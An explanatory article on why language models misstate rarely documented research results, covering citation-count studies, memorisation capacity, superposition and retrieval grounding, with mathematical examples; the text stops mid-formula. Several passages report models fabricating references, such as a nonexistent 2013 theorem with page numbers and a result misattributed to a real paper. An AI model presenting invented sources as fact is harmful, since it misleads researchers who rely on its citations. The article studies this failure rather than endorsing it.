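# Why language models get rarely documented research results wrong, and what grounding answers in retrieved sources changes

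## What makes a result rare, and how a language model comes to know it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, work by continuing a piece of text. Because people have written down so much of what they know, a good continuation of a question is very often a correct answer. Models do well on facts that thousands of documents repeat, but worse on specialised results, meaning theorems, lemmas or findings that few documents state and mainly experts in one area know. Wrong answers about these results tend to sound as confident as right ones. Mathematics shows the problem unusually clearly, because a theorem is so precise that a small slip in stating it can make it false.

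### From text to weights

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a language model as a machine that predicts the next token. A token is roughly a word or a piece of one; "unbelievable", for example, might split into "un", "believ" and "able". Developers fix the vocabulary of tokens before training. The model is a function, $p_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the function. It takes any finite string of tokens and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce an answer, the program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the string and repeats.

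Pretraining sets the weights. The training program works through an enormous collection of text, and for each passage of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it adjusts $\theta$ so as to reduce

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

a penalty that grows whenever the model gave a low probability to the token that really came next. Suppose a passage reads "the angle in a semicircle is a right angle". Each time a sentence like this turns up, training nudges the weights so that "right" becomes a little more probable after "the angle in a semicircle is a". After enough nudges the model completes the sentence with no document in front of it. What a model can state from its weights alone is its parametric knowledge. (The penalty contains no term for truth. Predicting a false sentence that many people have copied reduces it just as well.)

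After pretraining, a language model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further to behave as an assistant. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes both stages. The model was pretrained on public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, then post-trained into an assistant. Its knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends, is June 2026.

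Training leaves no record of where a fact came from, because thousands of passages adjust the same weights. A model can therefore answer a question correctly and still invent the citation. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this in *Cite Pretrain*. They continued the pretraining of two small open models, Qwen-2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on documents that each carried a title. Putting the title at the end of the document helped only when the question stayed close to the document's wording. So they added synthetic questions and answers that trained the models to link titles to facts and facts to titles, which raised citation precision by up to 30.2 percentage points over the simpler method. GPT-4.1, a commercial model without this training, gave more correct answers than the Qwen models but less reliable citations than the specially trained ones. Learning a fact and learning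 its source are apparently separate tasks for a model, and ordinary pretraining teaches facts much better than sources.

### The parts of a theorem

A theorem is a proved statement that if certain objects meet certain conditions (the hypotheses), then something else is true (the conclusion). Thales's theorem, from school geometry, is an example: if A, B and C are distinct points on a circle and the line AC is a diameter, then the angle ABC is a right angle. The objects are a circle and three points. The hypotheses are that the points are distinct and lie on the circle, and that AC passes through the centre.

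The theorem needs every one of its hypotheses. If AC is a chord as long as the radius instead of a diameter, the angle at B is 30 or 150 degrees, depending on which side of the chord B lies. If AC is still a diameter, the angle is always more than 90 degrees when B is inside the circle and always less when B is outside. If B coincides with A, there is no angle. Each altered version still sounds like geometry, and a reader who half remembers the theorem could easily miss the error.

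In research mathematics, a single condition can matter much more, because changing one number in the hypotheses can turn a trivial statement into an open problem or a false claim. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps from $n$-dimensional complex space to itself whose Jacobian determinant (roughly, the factor by which the map stretches space near each point) is a nonzero constant. It asserts that such a map never sends two different points to the same place. This is easy to prove for $n = 1$, since a polynomial with a constant nonzero derivative is linear. The conjecture is open for $n = 2$ and false for every $n \geq 3$. Liu recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample in July 2026, which he had found with Claude Fable 5.

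Research theorems are also harder to understand from their statements alone than Thales's theorem. Alexander, Leonen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* that the statement usually runs to three or four sentences at most. It may also depend on notation or assumptions set earlier in the paper, such as that all rings are commutative. Without that context, the same words can express a different theorem.

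A trial at Google DeepMind shows how much can go wrong at this point. Since 2023, Thomas Bloom has run a website that collects the many open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on the Gemini Deep Think model, on the 700 problems then listed there as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Of the 200 answers that human graders could definitely mark right or wrong, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those answered the question Erdős had meant. Some of the other 50 resulted from flawed wording on the site or in Erdős's own papers. Most often, though, Aletheia misread a term such as "convolution" or "completeness", choosing a legitimate meaning but not the intended one, because nobody had given it the site's definitions.

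### Why most results are rare

Named theorems are a tiny and unrepresentative sample of mathematics. Alexander and colleagues gathered 9.2 million statements, nearly all from preprints, and the largest group was lemmas, the auxiliary results that an author proves on the way to something else. There were 3.28 million lemmas and 2.86 million statements labelled "theorem", and the rest were propositions and corollaries. The collection averages about sixteen statements per paper. A title and abstract can mention one or two of them, and the others appear in later sections that only readers with a particular need will search.

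Few of the results in a paper get repeated elsewhere. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) measures this roughly, using citations that point to one numbered result, such as "Theorem 3.2 of [12]". The 4,244 papers with at least one result cited this way contained about 96,000 results, and later papers cited only 8.5% of them by number. The method is noisy because the numbering in a preprint does not always match the version that people cite, and it misses authors who restate a lemma without giving its number. But the sample excludes papers with no such citations, so the share across all papers is probably lower still.

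Written text in general is lopsided in the same way. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey, describes the frequency of facts in web text as roughly a power law, in which a small fraction of facts appear very often and most appear rarely. In the simplest such law, the number of mentions is inversely proportional to rank, so if the most popular theorem had a million mentions, the thousandth would have a thousand and the millionth would have one. The many rarely mentioned facts make up the long tail, which includes most of the mathematical literature. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found across dozens of models that a model recalls a topic better when the topic appears more often in its training text.

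A result can be missing from a model's parametric knowledge for different reasons, which call for different remedies. The simplest reason is that the result has been published in very few places, so a person or program has to find it. One of the Erdős problems that Aletheia solved, number 1089, had already been answered in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have noticed that they were settling a question of Erdős's. Such cases are common enough that Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), could list ten Erdős problems for which GPT-5 found published solutions that the site had not recorded.

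A result can also be rare because it is recent. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is among the most discussed pieces of mathematics of 2026, but it appeared a month after Claude Fable 5.1's June cutoff, so that model's training text presumably treats the conjecture as open in three dimensions. Badhe and colleagues call such facts the "New Tail". They are rare only relative to a given model, and may be common in the next model's training text. This is little help to researchers at the frontier, because new results keep appearing after each model's cutoff.

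Some results were never published. Mathematicians speak of "folk theorems", which *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* (2020) describes as widely used and accepted despite lacking a clear source in the literature. Other unpublished results may not even be widely known. Feng and colleagues find it plausible that people had already discovered all of Aletheia's seemingly new solutions years ago, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems, and had not thought them worth writing up. A better search engine helps with the remark from 1981, and an up-to-date one helps with the counterexample from July, but neither can find a result that nobody wrote down. The only way to get such a result is to work it out again.

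### Recall and derivation

A model can get a theorem right either by recalling it from parametric knowledge, because the training text contained it, or by deriving it through reasoning, whether or not the training text contained it.

Anyone who knows a little about triangles could derive Thales's theorem without having seen it before. Let O be the centre of the circle. The segments OA, OB and OC are all radii, so the triangles OAB and OBC each have two equal sides and therefore two equal angles. Call the angle at A $\alpha$ and the angle at C $\beta$. Then OB splits the angle at B into $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The angles of the triangle ABC add up to 180 degrees, so $\alpha + (\alpha + \beta) + \beta = 180$, and the angle at B, which is $\alpha + \beta$, must be 90 degrees.

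But working with isosceles triangles won't reveal the name "Thales", or that some writers credit Pythagoras instead, or that Euclid proves the theorem in the third book of the *Elements*. A person or a model has to have read these historical facts somewhere. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) similarly notes that when a quiz question asks for the name of a fallacy such as *argumentum ad ignorantiam*, even a human reader typically could not derive it without prior exposure to the term.

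It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a model has recalled an answer or derived it. Current models often write out long reasoning before they answer, and they may do so in either case. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes two things that such reasoning can do. It can combine known facts into an answer that the model does not store, or it can help the model recall an answer already in its weights. The paper's example of recall is the first concert of the band Oasis. A model may complete the relevant Wikipedia sentence correctly and yet fail the direct question until it first writes something about the band's early days in Manchester.

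The cleanest tests of derivation therefore use open problems, which have no complete solution in the literature for a model to reproduce. Epoch AI built its benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős* from such problems for this reason. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) draws on a public register of AI work on the Erdős problems, which by mid-2026 had at least 57 entries with no significant human involvement and no comparable literature that anyone had identified. In one case, described in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, ChatGPT skipped the first steps that everyone else had tried and used a formula well known in neighbouring parts of mathematics. The model therefore probably recalled the formula, and the new part was applying it to this problem. The strongest example came on 20 November 2026, when Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had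 found with Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that two Lean organisations certified the next day that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis.

Models of this strength can evidently derive a great deal that they cannot recall. That may be enough for a user who only needs a lemma to be true, but it does not establish who proved the result first. The same register has at least 24 further entries where comparable literature was found only after the AI's solution. At Google DeepMind, Feng and colleagues at one stage counted nine new solutions by Aletheia, but the count fell to four as they and outside experts searched the literature. None of the drop was due to mathematical errors. For four other problems, Aletheia had produced a correct solution that people later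 found in print. The team saw no sign of copying in its reasoning logs, but they could not exclude that the solutions had come from the training text, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". A Lean certificate cannot resolve this because it verifies only the argument, not its history.

Often a model can neither recall a result nor derive it. It may then produce a fabrication, which is a false or invented statement, theorem or reference presented as fact. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from a model without internet access. The model based its answer to a knot theory question on "Theorem 3.1" of a 2013 journal article that does not exist, and gave authors, volume and page numbers for it. The alternative is abstention, or declining to answer. Aletheia, which has a separate step for checking its own solutions, answered fewer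 than 60% of a set of PhD-level exercises in early 2026, and more than 82% of those answers were correct.

The main remedy for what a model cannot recall is retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages before it answers. The aim is grounding, meaning that an identified source supports each claim in the answer, but retrieval does not guarantee this. After training in the use of web search, the DeepMind model mostly stopped inventing papers, but in one answer it attributed a "classical result" on prime factors to a real 1976 paper by Galambos that does not contain the result.

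## How accuracy falls as a result becomes rarer

To measure how strongly recall depends on rarity, researchers need to know how often a fact occurs in a model's training text. This is hard to count even when the text is public, because a search for one sentence misses other wordings of the same fact, and hundreds of gigabytes are too much to read. Researchers have therefore used substitutes that are easier to count, such as documents that mention two names together, visits to a Wikipedia page, or citations.

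### Counting documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) took two standard collections of factual questions and counted, for each question, the documents that contained both the main name in the question and the answer. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, this would mean counting documents that mention both Dante and Florence, which will often give his birthplace. To find the documents, they ran an entity linker, a program that finds names in text and matches each one to an entry in a database, over 2.1 terabytes of public training text.

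The count of relevant documents is rough. The team read one counted document for each of 300 questions, and only 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question, while another 27% contained something relevant. Accuracy still followed the count closely. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters (weights), answered about 25% of questions correctly when roughly ten documents were counted as relevant, and more than 55% when ten thousand were.

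To test whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues measured how well people answered questions with the source text in front of them, and people did best on the rare ones. The team also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a public collection of web pages, then deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, about 30% of the collection, and trained the model again from scratch. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had only ever had a few. The second model also had 30% less training overall, which probably explains a little of the drop. But the questions stayed the same and only the text changed, so this is much better evidence than the correlation that having fewer relevant documents causes lower accuracy.

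There does not seem to be a fixed number of repetitions after which a model knows a fact. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), which describes models trained on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia, notes that a model can answer a question correctly at one point in training and get it wrong later. These studies therefore plot accuracy as a curve against the number of times a model has encountered the fact.

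Kandpal and colleagues found that, on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its size. By extending that line, they concluded that a model would need $10^{18}$ parameters to match human accuracy, though their introduction gives $10^{15}$. Even the smaller figure is more than 5,000 times the size of the largest BLOOM. This suggests that increasing size alone was a slow way to improve accuracy on these questions, but an extrapolation that long, from one family of models released in 2022, is not a reliable forecast of the size needed.

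Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used a simpler measure of rarity, the monthly views of the Wikipedia page about a question's subject. They generated 14,000 questions from a public database of facts and tested ten models on them. GPT-3, then the strongest of the ten, answered 35% correctly. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, it scored 19%, and a model with only 6 billion parameters scored 15%. Guessing accounts for part of even these scores, since a person's name often reveals their nationality, and "red" is a reasonable guess when a question asks for a colour.

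Mallen and colleagues concluded that increasing model size improved accuracy mainly on popular subjects, whereas Kandpal and colleagues saw steady gains on rare ones too. The two groups may have meant different things by "rare", since a fact with 90 relevant documents counts as rare in one study and might not in the other.

Two studies found that giving models retrieved text improves their accuracy on rare facts. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, the usual trend reversed, and the models did slightly better on rare questions than on common ones, as people do. Supplying three paragraphs from a keyword search also raised accuracy at every level of rarity, especially for rare facts. Mallen and colleagues found that a model with 2.7 billion parameters and one retrieved paragraph beat GPT-3 without retrieval on the 4,000 least popular questions.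 On popular subjects, retrieval sometimes made large models less accurate, because misleading paragraphs led them to wrong answers on questions they had answered correctly without retrieval.

### Asking who wrote a paper

In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) tested knowledge closer to research results than birthplaces are. They asked models who wrote particular scientific papers and used citation counts to measure rarity. They started from a random sample of ten million records and filtered it down to 1.92 million papers in English whose details they could confirm in a second database. Half of these papers had seven citations or fewer, and 37% had at most two. A random sample of them would have contained almost no famous papers, so the team grouped the papers by field and citation count and took at most 100 from each group, which gave 9,108 papers across eight fields.

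Each model received a paper's title and year and had to reply with only a list of authors. It could not search the web, and the instructions did not allow it to decline to answer. The results therefore measure what a model recalls from its parameters when it has to answer, and they will overstate how often a chatbot gives a wrong name when it can search or say it doesn't know.

A paper can have many authors, so the team needed a score that gives partial credit. Let $M$ be the number of names that appear in both the model's list and the real one, $H$ the number that only the model gives, and $U$ the number of real authors it leaves out. Then

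$$\text{error rate} = \frac{H + U}{M + H + U}.$$

Suppose Ahmed, Brown and Chen wrote a paper and the model answers "Ahmed, Davis". Ahmed is a match, Davis is a fabrication, and Brown and Chen are missing, so $M = 1$, $H = 1$ and $U = 2$. The error rate is 3/4, or 75%. This measure is strict enough that if a paper has two authors and the model gets one right and one wrong, the error rate is 67%.

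For papers with at most two citations, the error rate was above 98% for all three models. For papers with more than 4,096 citations, it was 36.4% for GPT-4o, 36.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 16.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the improvement occurs among the most cited papers. GPT-4o's error rate was still above 90% for papers with 129 to 256 citations, and only about 1.5% of the 1.92 million papers have more than that. When each citation range is weighted by its share of the collection, GPT-4o's average error rate is roughly 97%.

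Highly cited papers may differ from obscure ones in other ways, so Zhong and colleagues fitted a regression that also included the number of authors, title length, year and field. The odds of an error still fell by about 35% with each doubling of citations. For example, if the error rate is 90%, the odds are 9 to 1. One doubling lowers them to about 5.9 to 1, an error rate of 85%.

The sample included 1,088 mathematics papers, with an average of 2.2 authors each. GPT-4o's mean error rate on them was 90.1%, between its rates for physics (85.0%) and materials science (97.1%). The rank correlation between citations and error was −0.36 for GPT-4o, −0.46 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where −1 would mean that the error rate always falls as citations rise, and 0 that there is no trend. Few mathematics papers have more than 2,048 citations, so these figures provide little evidence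 about the most cited papers.

The models also seemed to have learned how many authors a paper in each field typically has, even when they got the names wrong. For single-author papers, they gave an average of 2.1 names in mathematics, 1.9 of them wrong, and 3.1 in medicine, where teams are larger.

### Do citations measure what a model has read?

The companies behind these three models do not publish their training text, so Zhong and colleagues compared citation counts with two large open collections of text. They counted how often the titles of 6,048 papers each appeared together with the first author's name. In the larger collection, the average count was 0.02 for papers with at most two citations, 3 for papers with 65 to 128, and 661 for papers with more than 4,096.

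The median count was zero in every citation range except the highest, where it was 4.5, so a few papers with very high counts produced most of the trend in these averages. The counts also depended on exactly how the titles were written, because the search matched exact strings. Capitalising every word of the titles reduced the average for the most cited papers from 661 to 18. Citation counts therefore seem to be a reasonable guide to frequency across large groups of papers, but not for any single paper.

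The open collections are not the ones these models learned from, but this is a smaller problem. Kandpal and colleagues compared five public collections gathered by different methods and found that facts with few relevant documents in one usually had few in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A commercial developer's training text would have to be very unusual to reverse this ranking of facts.

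Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, did not need a proxy for what a model had seen in training, because they used OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is entirely public. They wrote multiple-choice questions from web pages and academic papers in that text, and compared them with questions about events after the models' release. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, correctly answered 83% of the academic questions, 80% of the web questions and about 44% of the questions about later events. The gap is partly artificial, because the team had removed any later-event question that one of the models could answer without seeing the choices. But the comparison confirms that these models do far better on questions about text they have seen.

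### Recognition without recall

A model that gives the wrong authors may never have stored the right ones, or it may have stored them but failed to retrieve them. Zhong and colleagues tried to tell these apart by giving GPT-4o a multiple-choice test on the same 9,108 papers. Each question offered the true author list and three wrong lists of the same length, made of random names from the same field. Guessing would get 25% right on average, so the team rescaled the scores to put guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 100%. For papers with at most two citations, GPT-4o picked the right list about 84% of the time, or 79% after rescaling.

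Random names make the test easy, because a model might pick the right list by recognising one author or knowing that one of them works on the topic in the title. In a harder version, each wrong list kept the true first author and replaced one of the others with someone who had written papers with the first author. For papers with one author, the wrong answers were three of that author's collaborators.

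| Citations | Recall | Recognition, random wrong names | Recognition, one collaborator swapped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.9% | 78.9% | 52.8% |
| 17–32 | 3.3% | 92.5% | 65.5% |
| 129–256 | 7.5% | 98.3% | 78.7% |
| 1,025–2,048 | 27.1% | 98.2% | 86.8% |
| More than 4,096 | 64.5% | 100% | 94.5% |

Recall here is 100% minus the error rate. GPT-4o marked its own lists, which gives almost the same results as automatic matching. Even in the harder test, GPT-4o recognised far more than it could recall. Zhong and colleagues conclude that most of the errors are failures of retrieval.

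This is plausible, but the test may be easier than it looks. Suppose the correct list is "Ahmed, Brown, Chen" and the wrong lists are "Ahmed, Brown, Evans", "Ahmed, Fischer, Chen" and "Ahmed, Brown, Gupta". Every true author appears at least twice, while Evans, Fischer and Gupta each appear once, so a student who had never heard of the paper could pick the right list by looking for the repeated names. This method fails for papers with one or two authors, and whenever all three wrong lists replace the same person. There is no evidence that GPT-4o used it, but the recognition scores are probably best read as an upper limit on what the model knew about obscure papers.

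An experiment by Ye and colleagues also supports the idea that models store more information than they can produce in their answers. It tested facts about entities that appear exactly once in OLMo 2's training text. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) scored 84% on these facts, while the model's own answers scored 54%. The gap was smaller in larger models.

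Zhong and colleagues ran a related test on two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. They recorded the activations at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer, and fitted a linear formula to predict the paper's citation count from them. On papers not used to fit it, the formula explained 61.5% of the variation in the logarithm of citations for Qwen and 58.5% for Mistral. The words of the title alone explained 13%. So the models have some internal measure of how well known a paper is, and most of it does not come from the topic. The models also made errors less often on papers with higher predicted citation counts.

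The team tested whether this signal affects the answers by pushing each model's activations away from the pattern typical of correct answers, using 50 papers that the model usually got right. Qwen's error rate rose from 10% to 70%, and Mistral's from 36% to 82%. Random pushes of the same strength raised the rates to at most 48% and 52%, respectively. The signal therefore seems to affect recall, but pushing activations toward the pattern did not recover missing names for papers that the models got wrong.

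### Which details go first

A model can also reproduce part of a record correctly and fabricate the rest. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to recommend five papers on each of twenty topics in computer science, with full references, and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were completely correct and 17 matched no known paper. The other 68 described a real paper but had some of the details wrong.

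Niimi then measured how closely each reference to a real paper matched the true record. A program turned both into embeddings, lists of numbers that are closer together for more similar texts, and compared them. A score of 1 means they are practically identical, but one reference with invented co-authors, journal and page numbers still scored about 0.8. The scores rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count, which explained 56% of their variation.

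The paper reports two citation thresholds. The first, about 90 citations, is the midpoint of an S-shaped curve fitted to the scores. Niimi interprets it as the point where GPT-4.1 starts to shift from fabricating references to reproducing memorized ones. The second, about 1,200, comes from inspecting the data. Scores begin to cluster just below 1 near that point, and the least cited paper in the cluster had 1,248 citations.

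Neither number is a safe rule for users. Niimi's examples of errors include papers with 2,613, 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations. Zhong and colleagues found that, for papers with around 90 citations, GPT-4o recalled only about 6% of authors by their measure. The results probably differ partly because Niimi let the model choose the papers. It chose ones it could partly recall, and their median citation count was 818. Zhong and colleagues chose the papers themselves, so their results better indicate what happens when a user asks about a specific obscure paper. The two studies also used different models and scoring methods.

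Among the 68 partly correct references, titles and first authors became reliable at the lowest citation counts. Co-authors and journal names started to improve only at around 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers were unreliable even for famous papers. Niimi's explanation is that people mention a paper's title and first author in many places, but rarely give the volume and pages outside a reference list. Accuracy on the year was unrelated to citation count, possibly because the model was just guessing when the topic was popular. Zhong and colleagues saw a similar pattern within author lists. When GPT-4o correctly named at least one author of a paper, it missed the first author 42% of the time and the tenth 71% of the time.

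Some errors happened because a paper was too similar to other famous papers. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, and others have written surveys with similar titles. GPT-4.1 combined them into a nonexistent paper, "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", with seven of the real authors and a date of 2023.

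### From author names to theorems

None of these experiments asked a model to state a theorem, and there are several reasons why the numbers might not carry over.

A paper's citation count doesn't show how often a particular theorem in it is discussed. A useful theorem may appear in dozens of textbooks that never cite the original paper. Heavily cited papers whose individual theorems are rarely mentioned must be far more common, since *What makes a theorem interesting?* found that later papers cite few results by number. So a model's ability to say who wrote a well-known paper is weak evidence that it knows a particular lemma in it. *Predictable Confabulations* has a similar difficulty. It fits a law combining model size with the number of scholarly works on a topic, but a topic with more works also has more separate facts to remember.

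Omissions also matter more in theorems than in author lists. A list of four of a paper's five authors is still mostly useful, but a theorem stated with four of its five hypotheses may be false. If Niimi's explanation is right, models should be especially likely to get hypotheses wrong, because people discuss a theorem by its name and conclusion and often leave the exact conditions to the formal statement. This would fit the experience of half remembering a theorem, but it is a guess by analogy.

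Nobody can derive who wrote a paper, so questions about authorship test only recall. This makes for a clean experiment, but the results underestimate how well models can do in mathematics, where a strong model can sometimes work out a statement it does not remember. Derivation does not help much with recalling what a particular 1987 paper proved, though, because the model would first have to know what its authors chose to prove.

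Rarity does seem to matter when the answer is more than a name. Badhe and colleagues cite a medical study in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even though the prompt described the patient's symptoms. They also report that models do well on standard bar exam questions but invent answers about local statutes and rarely cited cases. Rare diseases may be harder to diagnose for other reasons, though, and questions about obscure papers may also be harder for other reasons. A regression can only partly rule these out. Kandpal and colleagues' retraining experiment does so properly, but only for general knowledge questions and a small model.

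The study is also limited by the models it tested. The newest of the three, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, and stronger models have appeared since. It made less than half as many errors as GPT-4o on the most famous papers, but both failed almost completely on papers with at most two citations. Zhong and colleagues suggest that more capable models improve mainly on well-known facts. Three models from three companies are too few to establish this, since they differ in much more than capability. A newer model might well reach each level of accuracy on less-cited papers, but the shift would have to be very large for it to recall who wrote the typical paper in this collection, which has seven citations.

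## Why rare facts are hard to store in a model and to recall from it

Kandpal and colleagues' retraining experiment showed that deleting documents about a fact makes a model worse at answering questions about it, but it did not show what goes wrong inside the model. There is evidence for three explanations. The model may never store the fact in its weights, it may store the fact too weakly to distinguish it from everything else there, or it may be able to complete a sentence containing the fact but fail to answer a question about it.

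### How many facts fit in a model

Storage is easiest to measure in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so specifying one birthplace out of 200 equally likely cities takes $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits. Nobody knows how many bits of fact an ordinary web page contains, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, made up as many as 20 million people, each with a random name, birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. Apart from the name, these details came to 47.6 bits per person. They turned the details into short biographies, trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on nothing else, and used each model's predictions to calculate how many bits it had learned.

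When each fact came up 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter at best, almost regardless of their shape, and none exceeded 2.3. At that rate, 100 million parameters hold the details of about four million people. When each fact came up only 100 times, the figure fell to about 1 bit. Badhe and colleagues explain that repetition matters because training on other text can undo what a model learned from one appearance of a fact before the fact appears again.

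Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher capacity than Allen-Zhu and Li did, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random strings of tokens, which have no patterns, so a model can only memorise them. This measures raw storage, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li measured the storage of facts that appeared in many different sentences.

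Either figure suggests that large models have plenty of room for mathematics. Suppose each of the 9.2 million statements collected by Alexander and colleagues takes 1,000 bits. (This is probably an overestimate, since Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks, about 20 billion words, contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge.) Even at 1 bit per parameter, a model with about 9 billion parameters could hold them all, and the largest open models are more than 100 times that size. But the 1-bit rate assumes 100 exposures, and a lemma stated in one preprint gets far fewer.

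Real training text also contains much other material. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li took seven-eighths of the training text from biographies of 100 million other people, far too many for the models to learn. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the amount the models stored about these facts fell by a factor of 20 compared with training without the extra text. Even with 1,000 exposures, they stored 1.3 times less than with 100 exposures and no extra text. Highly repetitive extra text did not cause this loss. Rare facts therefore seem to compete mainly with other rare facts, which is a problem for a research literature made up almost entirely of them. Putting a special marker in front of the useful biographies reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, apparently because the models learned which text was worth storing.

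Real models show the same dependence on size. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, on topics such as the founding years of little-known institutions. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of parameter count, which explained 91% of the variation. Newer models were not detectably better than older ones of the same size, although small new models often match large old ones on general benchmarks. Li's explanation is that developers can find more compact ways to encode a skill such as reasoning, but a founding year takes the same number of bits in any model.

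Li dropped any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. This makes accuracy more likely to rise with model size, so the fit probably looks better than it would have with those questions included. The hardest questions were difficult for every model. Even one with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name a computer scientist's field and one real piece of their work when the scientist had 10 to 50 citations.

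### Memorised but not usable

A model can also store a fact in a form that it can't use to answer questions. In an earlier part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) gave each of 100,000 imaginary people a single biography, always with the details in the same order. They trained a model until it could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly, then trained it further on questions and answers about half of the people. It answered 9.7% of the questions about the other half correctly. It did best on birth dates, which always came directly after the name, but still answered only 33% of those correctly. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, the model answered 96.6% of the questions correctly.

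When the model saw only one biography per person, neither more training nor a model more than five times as large fixed the problem. To find out why, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict each detail from the model's activations at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, the classifier could predict the employer only about 2% of the time until it reached the word just before the employer, where it was almost always right. The model had apparently tied the employer to the whole passage leading up to it, including the birth date and the degree, whereas a question contains only the person's name. With five shuffled biographies per person, the classifier could predict the employer nearly every time as soon as the person's name had appeared.

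Models trained on the web probably do better than this, because a fact that appears in only one wording can benefit from the variety of other text in the training data. In the same experiments, including varied biographies of some people also improved the model's answers about people who had only one biography.

Still, a lemma that appears once, in the middle of a proof and in that paper's notation, is much like a single biography. A model might continue the paper correctly but fail to produce the lemma for someone who describes the problem in other words.

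### How facts interfere with one another

A model stores facts together rather than each in a separate place. Networks represent features, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog", as directions in the space of their activations, and they represent more features than the space has dimensions, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines interference as what happens when a network reads out one feature and picks up part of the others that overlap with it.

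A layer with only two dimensions has room for two perpendicular directions, but it can represent three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. The network reads a feature by measuring how far the activation extends along that feature's direction. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the network can discard the negative ones. If the second feature is also active at strength 1, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the network still picks out the right two features, but at half strength. This arrangement works well as long as few features are active at once.

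More dimensions help, because directions chosen at random in a space of $m$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{m}$. With 100 dimensions that is 0.1, and with 10,000 it is 0.01. But training divides the space unequally. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained small neural networks to compress and reconstruct data in which some features were much more common than others. The common features got long, nearly perpendicular directions, while the rare ones got shorter directions that overlapped more. A rare feature therefore has a weaker signal and more interference.

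Liu and colleagues also examined four families of open language models. In wider models, the output-layer directions for different tokens overlapped less, roughly as the theory predicts, and prediction errors fell at about the predicted rate. These results give the theory some support, but tokens are much simpler than theorems. The researchers also mention a rival theory in which errors shrink with width at the same rate for a different reason, though they think it applies mainly to networks with capacity to spare. There is good evidence that language models use superposition, but it is less certain, though plausible, that interference is what makes them fail to recall rare facts.

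### Size and rarity in one formula

Smith, Shock and colleagues combined model size and rarity into a single formula in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from "health" to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", and used an automated service to check the 8,913 references the models returned. Each reference gained points for correct details and lost points for false ones, and the total was multiplied by a score for relevance to the topic. One of the researchers co-founded the checking service, so the other four tested it against human reviewers. Its verdicts matched theirs 94% of the time, and it never classified a fabricated reference as real.

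The formula is

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}},$$

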